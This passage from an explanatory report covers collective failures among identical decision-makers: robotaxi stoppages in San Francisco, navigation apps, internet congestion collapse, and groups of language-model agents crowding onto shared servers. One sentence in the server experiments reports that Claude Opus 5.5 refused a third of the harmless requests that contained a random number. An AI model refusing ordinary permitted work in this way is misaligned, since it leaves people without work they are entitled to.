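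They also fitted a bargaining model to the simulated speeds and estimated that human-driven vehicles got about 65% of the benefit from the road space that sorting freed up, and autonomous vehicles 35%. The scenarios did not include fully congested traffic, where the theory predicts that separating the two types is unlikely to help.

The reward is also not purely selfish. Chen and colleagues explain that it accounts for how lane changes affect surrounding traffic, so the lane-change penalty makes each vehicle bear part of an externality. Fewer lane changes are also the first step in the mechanism they describe. Training the same vehicles without the penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from self-interest alone.

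#### Why the results differ

The most important difference from the routing experiments is probably how many other vehicles have to cooperate before anyone benefits. On the ring, an autonomous vehicle can follow more closely as soon as it gets behind one other autonomous vehicle, so benefits can build up one pair at a time. In the routing experiments, the shorter route is worth taking only if enough other vehicles also stay off the longer one.

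Lane choices also give quicker feedback than route choices. A vehicle can find out within seconds whether a lane is faster and leave it if it isn't, while a vehicle choosing its daily route gets one result per trip, and that result depends on everyone else's choices that day.

The shared neural network may have helped, because all the autonomous vehicles on the ring improved one policy instead of adapting separately. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the city in Akman and colleagues' slides also had a shared policy. Chen and colleagues note that vehicles from different manufacturers might follow different policies, a case their experiment did not cover.

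The studies also make different comparisons. The ring-road experiment compares two ways of controlling lane changes among vehicles that are already autonomous, whereas the routing experiments replace human drivers who have already learned their routes. Learned lane changes could therefore improve a motorway even if learned route choice made the surrounding network worse.

### Signals that learn next to one another

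Traffic signals can learn in the same way. The state describes the approaching traffic and the current lights, and the action is to choose which movements get green. The moving-target problem arises here too, because each signal's policy determines when vehicles arrive at the next junction. If one signal learns to release longer groups of vehicles, its neighbour has to learn to serve them, and the neighbour's response then changes how much space is left on the road between them.

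*Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2022) tested whether training signals together would solve this problem. The reward was the negative of the total waiting time of vehicles within 200 metres of a junction. Independent methods trained each signal without information about the others' observations and actions. Cooperative methods used that information during training, but each signal then acted only on its own observations.

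The tests used simulated road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt, with ten runs from different random starting points. Independent training did at least as well as cooperative training, but the results varied with the layout:

- In the wider Ingolstadt area, where junctions can be far apart, only independent methods reached a stable policy.
- In the wider Cologne area, which is smaller and has fewer than half as many junctions, the independent methods performed similarly. One cooperative method, VDN, came close to the best of them.
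- On a corridor in Cologne with short distances between junctions, no learned controller improved on a fixed-time plan.

This pattern fits the idea of a moving target. Independent learning worked well where signals had less effect on one another and did not help on the corridor, where they had to coordinate most closely. Cooperative training failed there too, which shows only that the algorithms did not learn better coordination than the fixed plan provided. Coordination can still help. In the Bangkok study of six junctions, optimizing fixed timings jointly reduced delay compared with optimizing each junction separately.

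The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation. Ault and Sharon used default settings for the algorithms and suspect those settings explain why two cooperative methods failed on every network. The best independent method also represented traffic better, and it gave each signal a reward based on its own junction, whereas cooperative methods commonly give all signals a single reward for the whole network.

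A network-wide reward is closer to a city's goal, but it is hard to learn from. Suppose 21 signals receive the same score and 20 of them change their timing. The score might still fall even if the remaining signal makes a good decision. A local reward leaves out effects on other junctions but shows more clearly what the signal's own action did. Local rewards can therefore produce better traffic than a network-wide one if the algorithm can't work out how each signal contributes to the total.

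These results date from 2022, and newer methods may coordinate better. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) report that a signal controller that represents relationships between lanes reduced average delay by 24.1% compared with traditional methods. Its objective combines delay, safety and fairness between human-driven and autonomous vehicles. They varied the traffic density and the share of autonomous vehicles but simulated only one four-way junction, so the result can't show what happens when neighbouring signals also learn.

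#### Changes after training

Even signals that had learned to work well together could perform badly when conditions changed. Suppose a signal learned beside a neighbour that releases 20 vehicles once a minute. It might learn that a road stays quiet for a while after it clears, and give the next green to a side street. If an update makes the neighbour release 10 vehicles every 30 seconds, the total flow is the same, but the second group may arrive during the side-street green.

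Unlike a fixed plan, the signal can still detect those vehicles and respond, but it learned the value of each action from the old pattern of arrivals. Changes in demand cause a similar problem, for example when a new shopping centre sends more traffic along the side street. A signal that keeps learning can adjust, but its adjustments change the conditions for its neighbours. Stopping the learning avoids this but also prevents the signal from correcting an outdated policy.

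Ault and Sharon's learning curves show how signals performed while training on a given network, so they don't show how much a later change would matter. Researchers could test this by training a group of signals, freezing their policies, and then replacing one signal's controller or raising demand on one road. Delay across the whole network would show how well the frozen policies worked after the change. Letting the signals learn again, first one at a time and then all together, would show whether simultaneous learning reduced that delay or increased it.

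## Vehicles that make the same choice at the same moment

Vehicles that run the same software or follow the same navigation app can all make the same mistake within minutes of each other, whereas controllers that learn separately may make different ones. A choice that is sensible for one vehicle may overload a road when hundreds of others make it too.

### The arithmetic of a shared choice

Suppose 100 vehicles each take a road with probability one half, and the road has room for 60. If they choose independently, 50 take the road on average, and more than 60 take it about 2% of the time. If a single coin toss decides for all 100, the average is still 50, but they overload the road half the time.

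For N vehicles that each choose the road with probability p, the variance of the number on the road is:

- Np(1 − p) if the choices are independent
- N²p(1 − p) if the choices are identical

In the example, these variances are 25 and 2,500, so the standard deviations are 5 and 50 vehicles. Between the two extremes, if the choices of any two vehicles have correlation ρ, the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. In a large group, even a weak correlation greatly increases the standard deviation. With 10,000 vehicles, a ρ of 0.01 makes it about ten times as large as it would be if the choices were independent.

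When vehicles choose independently, an overload becomes less likely as the number of vehicles grows. If 1,000 vehicles choose independently and the road has room for 600, the number that take it has a standard deviation of only 16, so an overload is practically impossible. If all 1,000 made the same choice, they would still overload the road half the time.

Not every vehicle has to share the choice. In this version of the 100-vehicle example, some vehicles follow one coin toss and the rest toss their own:

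| Vehicles sharing one choice | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 60 on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 7 | 6% |
| 20 | 11 | 23% |
| 30 | 16 | 43% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |

Suppose 100 vehicles choose between two identical roads, where a trip takes one second for each vehicle on the road. An even split gives everyone a 50-second trip. If the vehicles choose independently, the average is 50.5 seconds, only 1% more, but if they all make the same choice, every trip takes 100 seconds. The danger therefore comes from identical choices rather than central control, since a controller that counts the vehicles it has sent to each road can do slightly better than independent drivers.

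### How an app fills a shortcut

A navigation app estimates travel times from vehicles that have already used a road, and gives all its users much the same estimate. Their own choices may make the estimate out of date by the time they reach the road.

Suppose that 100 drivers set off every ten minutes. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A shortcut takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every five drivers in the same group who use it. The app shows the travel times of the previous group. If everyone follows the app:

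1. The shortcut is empty, so the app shows 10 minutes. All 100 drivers take it, and the trip takes 30 minutes.
2. The app shows 30 minutes to the next group, who all stay on the main road and take 20 minutes.
3. The shortcut is empty again, so the app sends the third group there.

The average trip takes 25 minutes, five more than if nobody had known about the shortcut. The result depends on how many drivers use the app. If the others always stay on the main road, the averages are:

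| Share using the app | Trip on the shortcut (minutes) | Average trip for all drivers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not used | 20 |
| 25% | 15 | 18.75 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 25, for every other group | 21.9 |
| 100% | 30, for every other group | 25 |

A 25% share happens to give the system optimum. Between 25% and 50%, the average travel time rises because selfish drivers crowd the shortcut, as they would with perfect information. Above 50%, the further increase comes entirely from delayed information. With current information, drivers would stop entering the shortcut once it took 20 minutes, so the average would never exceed 20 minutes.

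The same app would be very useful after a crash. If the main road took 60 minutes, even sending all 100 drivers down the shortcut would halve their travel time. Information helps most when its users did not cause the delay it reports and the alternative route has room for them.

### What simulations of navigation services found

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used routes recommended by Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings, and raised the share of vehicles following them from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other vehicles took randomly altered versions of the fastest route, to imitate drivers with imperfect knowledge.

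When a small share of vehicles used navigation, traffic used slightly more of the network than it did with no navigation. Above a share of about 25% to 50%, it used less. At full adoption in heavy traffic, 12–14% fewer road segments carried at least one vehicle in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome. The share of carbon dioxide emitted on motorways and main arterial roads, which make up about 6% of the network, rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

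Concentrating traffic did not always increase total emissions. In heavy traffic, the results differed by city:

| City | Effect on emissions as adoption rose | Where the services sent traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | Largest reduction at 70–80% adoption, smaller beyond that | An arterial road in moderate use |
| Milan | Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption; Mapbox and Bing did best at 60–70% | Main roads in light use |
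| Rome | Best at 20–70%, depending on the service; four of the six services eventually raised emissions, by 0.5–9.1% | Main roads already in heavy use |

This fits the shortcut example, where the app helped as long as the alternative had spare room. A test on an artificial grid suggests that crowding alone is not enough to cause harm. Emissions kept falling even as routes became less varied when all vehicles had the same origin and destination, but the benefit levelled off when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle.

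Competition between apps may not help much. Routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations in which drivers used a mix of services gave similar results. TomTom's eco-routing setting, which accounts for fuel use, followed the same pattern because it also optimizes each trip separately.

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic rather than live conditions. The simulations therefore test the effect of similar advice, but not the swings that delayed information can cause. The researchers think feedback between apps and drivers would make the real effect larger, but it could also make the effect smaller, because a live app can steer drivers away from a congested road. The benefit at low adoption also depends on how badly the simulated drivers choose routes without an app. They could perceive a road's travel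 time as up to five times the true one, although the results were similar with both more and less error.

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a day of changing traffic in Salt Lake City. They gave some drivers the quickest route based on travel times updated every ten minutes. These drivers saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions on average. Those whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%. Information up to ten minutes old was therefore still useful at that level of traffic and adoption.

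The study can't show whether Google Maps reduced system cost, because it reports savings only for the rerouted drivers. It leaves out any delay they caused other drivers on their new roads or relieved on their old ones. Its data also come from December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced congestion. The researchers, who worked at Google, expect larger savings in heavier traffic, but the Rome simulations suggest that savings can turn into losses in such traffic if enough drivers follow the advice.

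### The San Francisco power cut

The vehicles in a robotaxi fleet share traffic information, run the same software, and call on the same staff when they need help, so one unusual event can stop many of them.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

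Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation:

1. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed.
2. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which produced a sudden spike in these requests.
3. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.
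4. After city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. It also says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

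The power cut would have caused severe congestion even without robotaxis, and Waymo calls the dark signals the main cause of the gridlock. Robotaxis were stopped for at least 53 hours in total, but that figure doesn't measure how long other drivers waited behind them. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. The evidence is strong that the fleet made the congestion worse and delayed emergency crews, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much.

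### Remote assistance as a shared bottleneck

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). A ratio like that can work well as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

This can happen abruptly. To take an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes one minute to answer. A waiting car stays where it is and sends no further requests.

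| Situation | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day: a request after every 2 hours of driving | 992 | 8 | 1 |
| Power cut: a request after every 15 minutes of driving | 300 | 700 | 35 |
| Power cut with 40 assistants | 600 | 400 | 10 |
| Power cut with half as many requests per hour of driving | 600 | 400 | 20 |

During the power cut, the 20 assistants can release only 20 cars a minute. Each released car drives for 15 minutes before it stops again, so 20 × 15 = 300 cars are moving at any time. The other 700 are waiting for help or receiving it. If the cars drove for an hour between requests, the assistants could keep up and the queue would almost disappear.

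The real figures could be quite different. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The order in which assistants answer also matters. The autonomous-vehicle researcher Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others. An assistant who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until the first one moves. Smith suggests that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may struggle to find the right order, and that handling the queue poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone.

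### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered in northern San Francisco to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars became stuck afterwards in and around the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, for different reasons this time. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

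Much of what went wrong that night was outside Waymo's control. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that the bridge closure removed one way out and that many people lost mobile phone service. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* adds that the city's plan for bus lanes on one street fell through and that an emergency blocked an express bus lane on another. Some drivers were still at a standstill after 1:30 a.m. Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted its vehicles.

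The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, put more of the blame on the fleet. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), he wrote that Waymo cars were already struggling with traffic and pedestrians before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, autonomous vehicles had stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets, trapping shuttle buses. More than 30 Waymo cars also got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours.

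The two accounts are partly compatible, in that congestion stopped the cars and the stopped cars then made the congestion worse. Lurie's further claim that the vehicles ultimately brought traffic to a standstill is harder to support, because a crowd that size leaving with the bridge closed could have stopped traffic without them. Lurie was also asking the state for stricter rules at the time. But if the cars were having trouble before the crowd left, the congestion afterwards can't fully explain why they stopped.

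The flat batteries fall between the two. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic. But an operator can decide how much charge a car needs before it enters a crowded area. Cars waiting in the same jam also lose charge at the same time. If a waiting car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, it uses 6 kilowatt-hours in three hours, enough to strand any car that was about to recharge. A stranded car can't drive away when the road clears, so it stays in the way until a tow truck removes it.

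It is less certain that the loss of phone service stopped the cars. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get remote help. He added that even with a working connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Neither Waymo's statement nor the local reports establish how many cars lost contact.

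### Why caution can fail at scale

Stopping to check is often the right decision for one car. Suppose a car at a dark signal blocks five drivers while an assistant takes one minute to answer. The check causes six vehicle-minutes of delay, which may be worth it to avoid a small risk of a crash. If hundreds of cars ask at once and each waits 35 minutes, each check causes at least 210 vehicle-minutes of delay and prevents no more crashes than before. Each new request also lengthens the wait for the other cars, an externality that a rule designed for one car leaves out.

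Waymo's account supports this explanation. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, found that they worked in smaller power cuts, and is now changing them to suit a larger fleet.

The same problem can arise without an emergency. Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You* describes how dozens of Waymo cars a day turned around in a San Francisco resident's driveway. One car turning there would have bothered nobody, but sometimes several arrived together and formed a line. The essay compares the cars to computers that lose their connection when a server restarts. If the computers all reconnect immediately, they may overload the server, so engineers make each one wait a random time and double the wait after every failure.

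Random waiting could also help a fleet spread its cars over several turning places or routes. It would be less useful at a dark signal, because a car waiting in a traffic lane is already blocking the road. The car would first need a place to stop out of the way of traffic.

Waymo's main change after the power cut was to reduce the number of requests. Product director Chinmay Jain told the March hearing that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting an assistant. In the illustration above, this would work better than doubling the number of assistants if it removed most of the requests. Waymo also said that it had trained more staff for its emergency hotline and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

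A bolder rule is still shared by every car, so if it is wrong for a certain kind of junction, every car will make the same error there. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that treats such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop may ignore their signals. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems at manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Fewer requests for help are an improvement only if the cars can handle these cases on their own.

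Waymo also points to its safety record, reporting 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Entrepreneur. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo responded to a CNN investigation by saying the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

Both points can be true, but they don't settle the question of fleet stoppages. A crash rate measures average safety per mile, whereas the harm from a stoppage depends on how many cars stop together and what they block. The 1,593 stoppages in the power cut equal only 0.4% of the 400,000 rides Waymo provided each week in February 2026. They might have caused little trouble if they had been spread over a week and all of Waymo's cities, but they happened in one city during a single outage. The crash figure is still a good reason not to judge the service by its traffic jams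 alone, since fewer serious injuries may well be worth some added delay.

Waymo has also tried running fewer cars when it expects trouble. It reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026, then paused service at around 11 a.m. as streets flooded (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A smaller fleet limits how many vehicles can fail together, but reducing it in time requires advance warning, which is possible for a storm but not for a substation fire.

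## AI agents competing for shared computing, energy and network capacity

The queue for Waymo's remote assistants shows how a shared digital service can fail when many machines need it at once. Software agents also share servers, wireless channels, charging stations and power grids, often on behalf of different owners. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that designing coordination in advance is impractical for agents that separate organizations build and deploy. The internet had a similar problem in the 1980s, and engineers largely solved it with rules that each computer could follow on its own.

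### How sensible retries slowed the early internet

Computers send data over the internet in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one. If no acknowledgement arrives within a time limit, the sender assumes that the packet is lost and sends it again. This is sensible for one computer, but Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, explained how it can overwhelm a busy network:

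1. A sudden load lengthens the queues inside the network, so acknowledgements take longer.
2. Time limits run out while packets are still waiting in the queues, and senders add copies of them.
3. The copies lengthen the queues further, so more time limits run out.
4. The queues fill up and the network discards packets, which the senders then replace.

Nagle called the result *congestion collapse*. The network is busy but carries mostly duplicates, and it stays that way. Adding memory for longer queues delays the collapse but makes it worse, because more duplicates build up before the network discards any.

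In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, only 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the senders' software. The recommended limit on how long a sender should wait for an acknowledgment before resending a packet worked only up to a load of about 30%. Above that, computers resent packets that were delayed but not lost. On one connection that began by sending at full speed, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data, and some data was sent five times.

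Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the senders rather than the network:

- The time limit now depends on how much acknowledgement times vary, as well as on their average.
- After each repeated failure, the sender waits longer before trying again, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. This is *exponential backoff*.
- A new connection starts with one packet in transit and adds another for each acknowledgement.
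- After a loss, the sender cuts the amount of data in transit by a fixed proportion. Otherwise it increases the amount in small, constant steps.

Senders slow down sharply but speed up gently because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. They detect congestion from lost packets, so they don't need a central controller. Jacobson's solution is still in use, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. In 1995 the Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe predicted that growing traffic would make the internet collapse, but Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* notes that it didn't.

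These rules depend on restraint. If everyone else backs off, a computer that keeps retrying gets served sooner. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, warned that software vendors might compete by making their products more aggressive until the internet was permanently congested. Floyd also reports a simulation of four data flows on one link. Three slowed down after losses and the fourth did not. The fourth flow's receiver had a slow connection that could accept only about 9% of what the shared link could carry. All figures are percentages of the shared link's capacity:

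| Sending rate of the unresponsive flow | Delivered by that flow | Delivered by the other three | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 17.5 | 8.4 | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The fourth flow soon gained nothing by sending faster, but it took almost all the capacity from the others. Because the other flows held back, they left more room for packets that the network would later discard, and total useful traffic fell by nearly 90%. Altruistic vehicles have a similar problem when selfish drivers take the road space they give up, but in the two-road example that only cancelled the benefit.

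### Why retries need to be random

Retrying less often doesn't help much if every computer retries at the same time. Suppose a server restarts and 10,000 clients try to reconnect. It can accept 500 connections a second, and refusing a request takes one-twentieth as much work as accepting one. If every client tries once a second, refusing all 10,000 requests takes the server's whole capacity, and no client connects. Doubling the wait after each failure doesn't fix this if all the clients wait equally long, because they still retry together.

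If each client instead picks a random moment in the next 40 seconds, about 250 requests arrive each second and the server can accept them all. Educated Guesswork describes the same idea in the original Ethernet, where all computers shared one wire. When two transmitted at once, each waited a random time before trying again. Waiting is slightly worse for any single computer than retrying immediately, but much better for the group.

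### Seven small language models and one scarce resource

Unlike those computers, AI agents can try to predict what others will do. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for C of them, and the system overloads if more than C try. An agent wins a round by using the resource when there is room or by holding back when the system overloads.

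The agents use small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model is given the number of agents that requested the resource in each recent round and predicts the next number. The surrounding program converts this prediction into the probability that there will be room. *Followers* tend to request the resource when the model predicts room, while *anti-followers* tend to do the opposite.

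Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, where N is the number of agents:

1. Each agent requests with probability C/N, independently of the others.
2. All agents use the same model, and each adjusts how closely it follows the forecast according to its rewards.
3. The agents use different models and always follow the forecast.
4. The agents use different models and also adjust how closely they follow it.
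5. The agents do all this and also form groups with others that behave similarly.

The simplest agents caused the fewest overloads when C/N was below about 0.5, while levels 4 and 5 did best above that ratio, with almost no overloads. At C = 2, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points because the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which limited how many acted together. When capacity was plentiful, grouping made overloads slightly more common.

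In the scarcest case, with room for one agent, the system at level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet followers won 84.2% of the time. Johnson concludes that some individuals profit while the system fails. But at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from correctly holding back, because there was room in only 8.5% of rounds. In one of Johnson's examples, medical devices share a wireless channel, and a device that won in this way would hardly ever send its data.

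#### Did the simplest agents know more?

The simplest agents may have done best under scarcity because Johnson gave them the correct request probability, C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents). The other agents are not given C or N. The program uses C to interpret their forecasts, but at levels 4 and 5 followers and anti-followers respond to that information in opposite ways. Their starting dispositions are evenly spaced from full follower to full anti-follower, so if all seven models made the same forecast, average demand would start at 3.5 requests whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that at level 5 average demand stayed around three to four requests even when there was room for more.

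Agents that flip fair coins also make 3.5 requests on average, without any intelligence or any knowledge of C. Their overload rate can be compared with that of Johnson's simplest agents:

| Capacity C | Requests with probability C/N | Fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

These two also cross between C = 3 and C = 4, close to C/N = 0.5. At C = 1, the coins overload the system about as often as the level 5 agents did. A crossover there therefore doesn't require intelligence, since it appears whenever agents that match their demand to capacity are compared with agents whose demand stays near half the group. The low overload rate at high capacity also comes with unused capacity, as 3.5 requests leave 2.5 of six places empty.

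Johnson also found the crossover in groups of 11 and 15 agents and with random starting dispositions. But random dispositions would also average about one half if drawn evenly, so the objection is largely right. The experiment shows that knowing the ratio of capacity to demand helps, but it is weak evidence that intelligence makes overloads worse. A fairer test would give C and N to every agent or to none.

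### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, did tell their agents both numbers. They tested groups of three or four agents, comparing three smaller commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) with three larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Newer models have since replaced all six.

With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the rate would have been 31.25%. Self-interest might explain this gap, though lack of information can't. Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximize their own scores, not to prevent overloads. If every agent makes a request with a probability of about 65%, none can improve its expected score by changing only its own behaviour, and the system overloads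 57% of the time. The smaller models' overload rate was close to this equilibrium rate, while the larger models' rate was well above it.

Model size may not be the reason, because the 43 runs also differed in group size, capacity, the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. Personality alone had a bigger effect. With three agents and capacity for one, larger models overloaded the system 25% of the time when told to be cautious and 89% of the time when told to be optimistic.

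The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With four agents, an overload requires at least three requests, so the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model, four-agent runs in a category whose members did so in only 20.6% of rounds on average. The two figures could not describe the same runs even if the category's other members had never contributed to an overload.

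### Current models and an idle server

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report a more carefully controlled test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In October 2026, they tested two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), two Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B.

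In the main test, server A has just recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still lists it as down. Nine jobs and one round remain. Server A can process six jobs and server B two, so a coordinated group could finish eight. If all nine agents chose a server independently with the best possible probability, they would finish 7.4 on average. The researchers then gave every agent a correct record showing that server A had just completed a job. In another version, each agent also received its own random number but no instructions for using it.

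| Model | Jobs finished without the record | With the record | With the record and a private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | About 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | About 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record, four of the models sent almost every job to server A and left server B idle, while Gemini sent too many to B. The agents crowded together because they had identical prompts and so responded in the same way. Selfishness doesn't explain the crowding at A, because an agent there had a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job but would have been certain to finish if it alone had switched to B. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were active did not reliably spread them out. Sol and Opus had the same problem even though they used more reasoning.

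Ezaki and colleagues tested whether the random numbers helped because they differed between agents. They gave all nine agents in a group either the same number or different ones, using the same set of numbers overall. Sol finished 5.12 jobs with shared numbers and 7.25 with different ones, although it chose server A almost equally often either way. This is strong evidence that identical inputs caused the loss. But whether random numbers help depends on the model. Haiku ignored them, Luna barely responded to them, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one.

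The crowding matters only when capacity and time are tight. With six jobs instead of nine, or one more round before the deadline, Luna and Haiku finished every job they could. When server A had room for only three jobs, sharing the record led too many agents to move there, which reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75 out of a possible five.

Agents can also all retry the same server at once. In a version of the experiment without a failure, 16 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose server A, the ten rejected agents then all chose B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. When the researchers hid the counts, the agents finished sooner. The navigation app that sent every other group of drivers down a shortcut produced the same back-and-forth pattern.

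#### When competitors use the same model

A stronger model may also lose its advantage as more agents adopt it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with 11 agents that repeatedly chose between two sides. In each round, agents on the less crowded side gained a point and the others lost one. A single agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.11 points more per round than the other ten, which used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents.

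When all 11 agents used Pro, each lost 0.40 points a round on average, compared with 0.26 when all used Flash-Lite. Agents choosing by coin flip would lose about 0.25. This was a pilot with one to three runs per setting, and the single Pro agent's advantage was within the noise. Chong and colleagues also show that the reversal doesn't require a stronger model, because any six of the 11 agents that follow the same rule tend to form the majority and so lose.

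### How far the comparison with roads holds

Limited capacity has much the same effect on roads and in digital systems. Traffic flow falls once density passes a critical level, and in congestion collapse, a digital system does less useful work as its load increases. The experiments with AI agents test crowding at a bottleneck, but they don't show whether adding a connection between digital services could slow everyone down, as adding a road can in Braess's paradox. That paradox needs routes that share some links but not others, and choosing between two servers is like choosing between two parallel roads.

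A resent packet lengthens other users' queues, much as one more car adds to other drivers' delay. Some digital systems make each computer respond to this congestion by giving up some of its own speed after a packet is lost, while a driver on a jammed road has no such built-in rule.

Agents adapt to one another in both road traffic and computer networks, but commuters may take days to change route, whereas internet senders adjust within seconds. Fast adjustment shortens an overload if the agents back off, but worsens it if they all retry. Delayed information causes problems in both settings, as the shortcut and server experiments show.

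The closest parallel between AI agents and traffic is probably that both can involve identical decision-makers. In a robotaxi fleet or a group of agents using one language model, every member can make the same minor error. A language model's answers vary somewhat at random, but Ezaki and colleagues found that this variation often wasn't enough to spread the agents out.

The comparison fails in several ways that mostly favour digital systems:

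- An operator can often add servers far faster than a city can add a road. This doesn't always help, as Nagle's example of extra memory shows, and it is much harder for electricity, where new supply may need power plants and cables.
- A server can refuse a request or raise its price at once, while a car that has already entered a full road still takes up space. But refusals use some capacity, and they may set off more retries.
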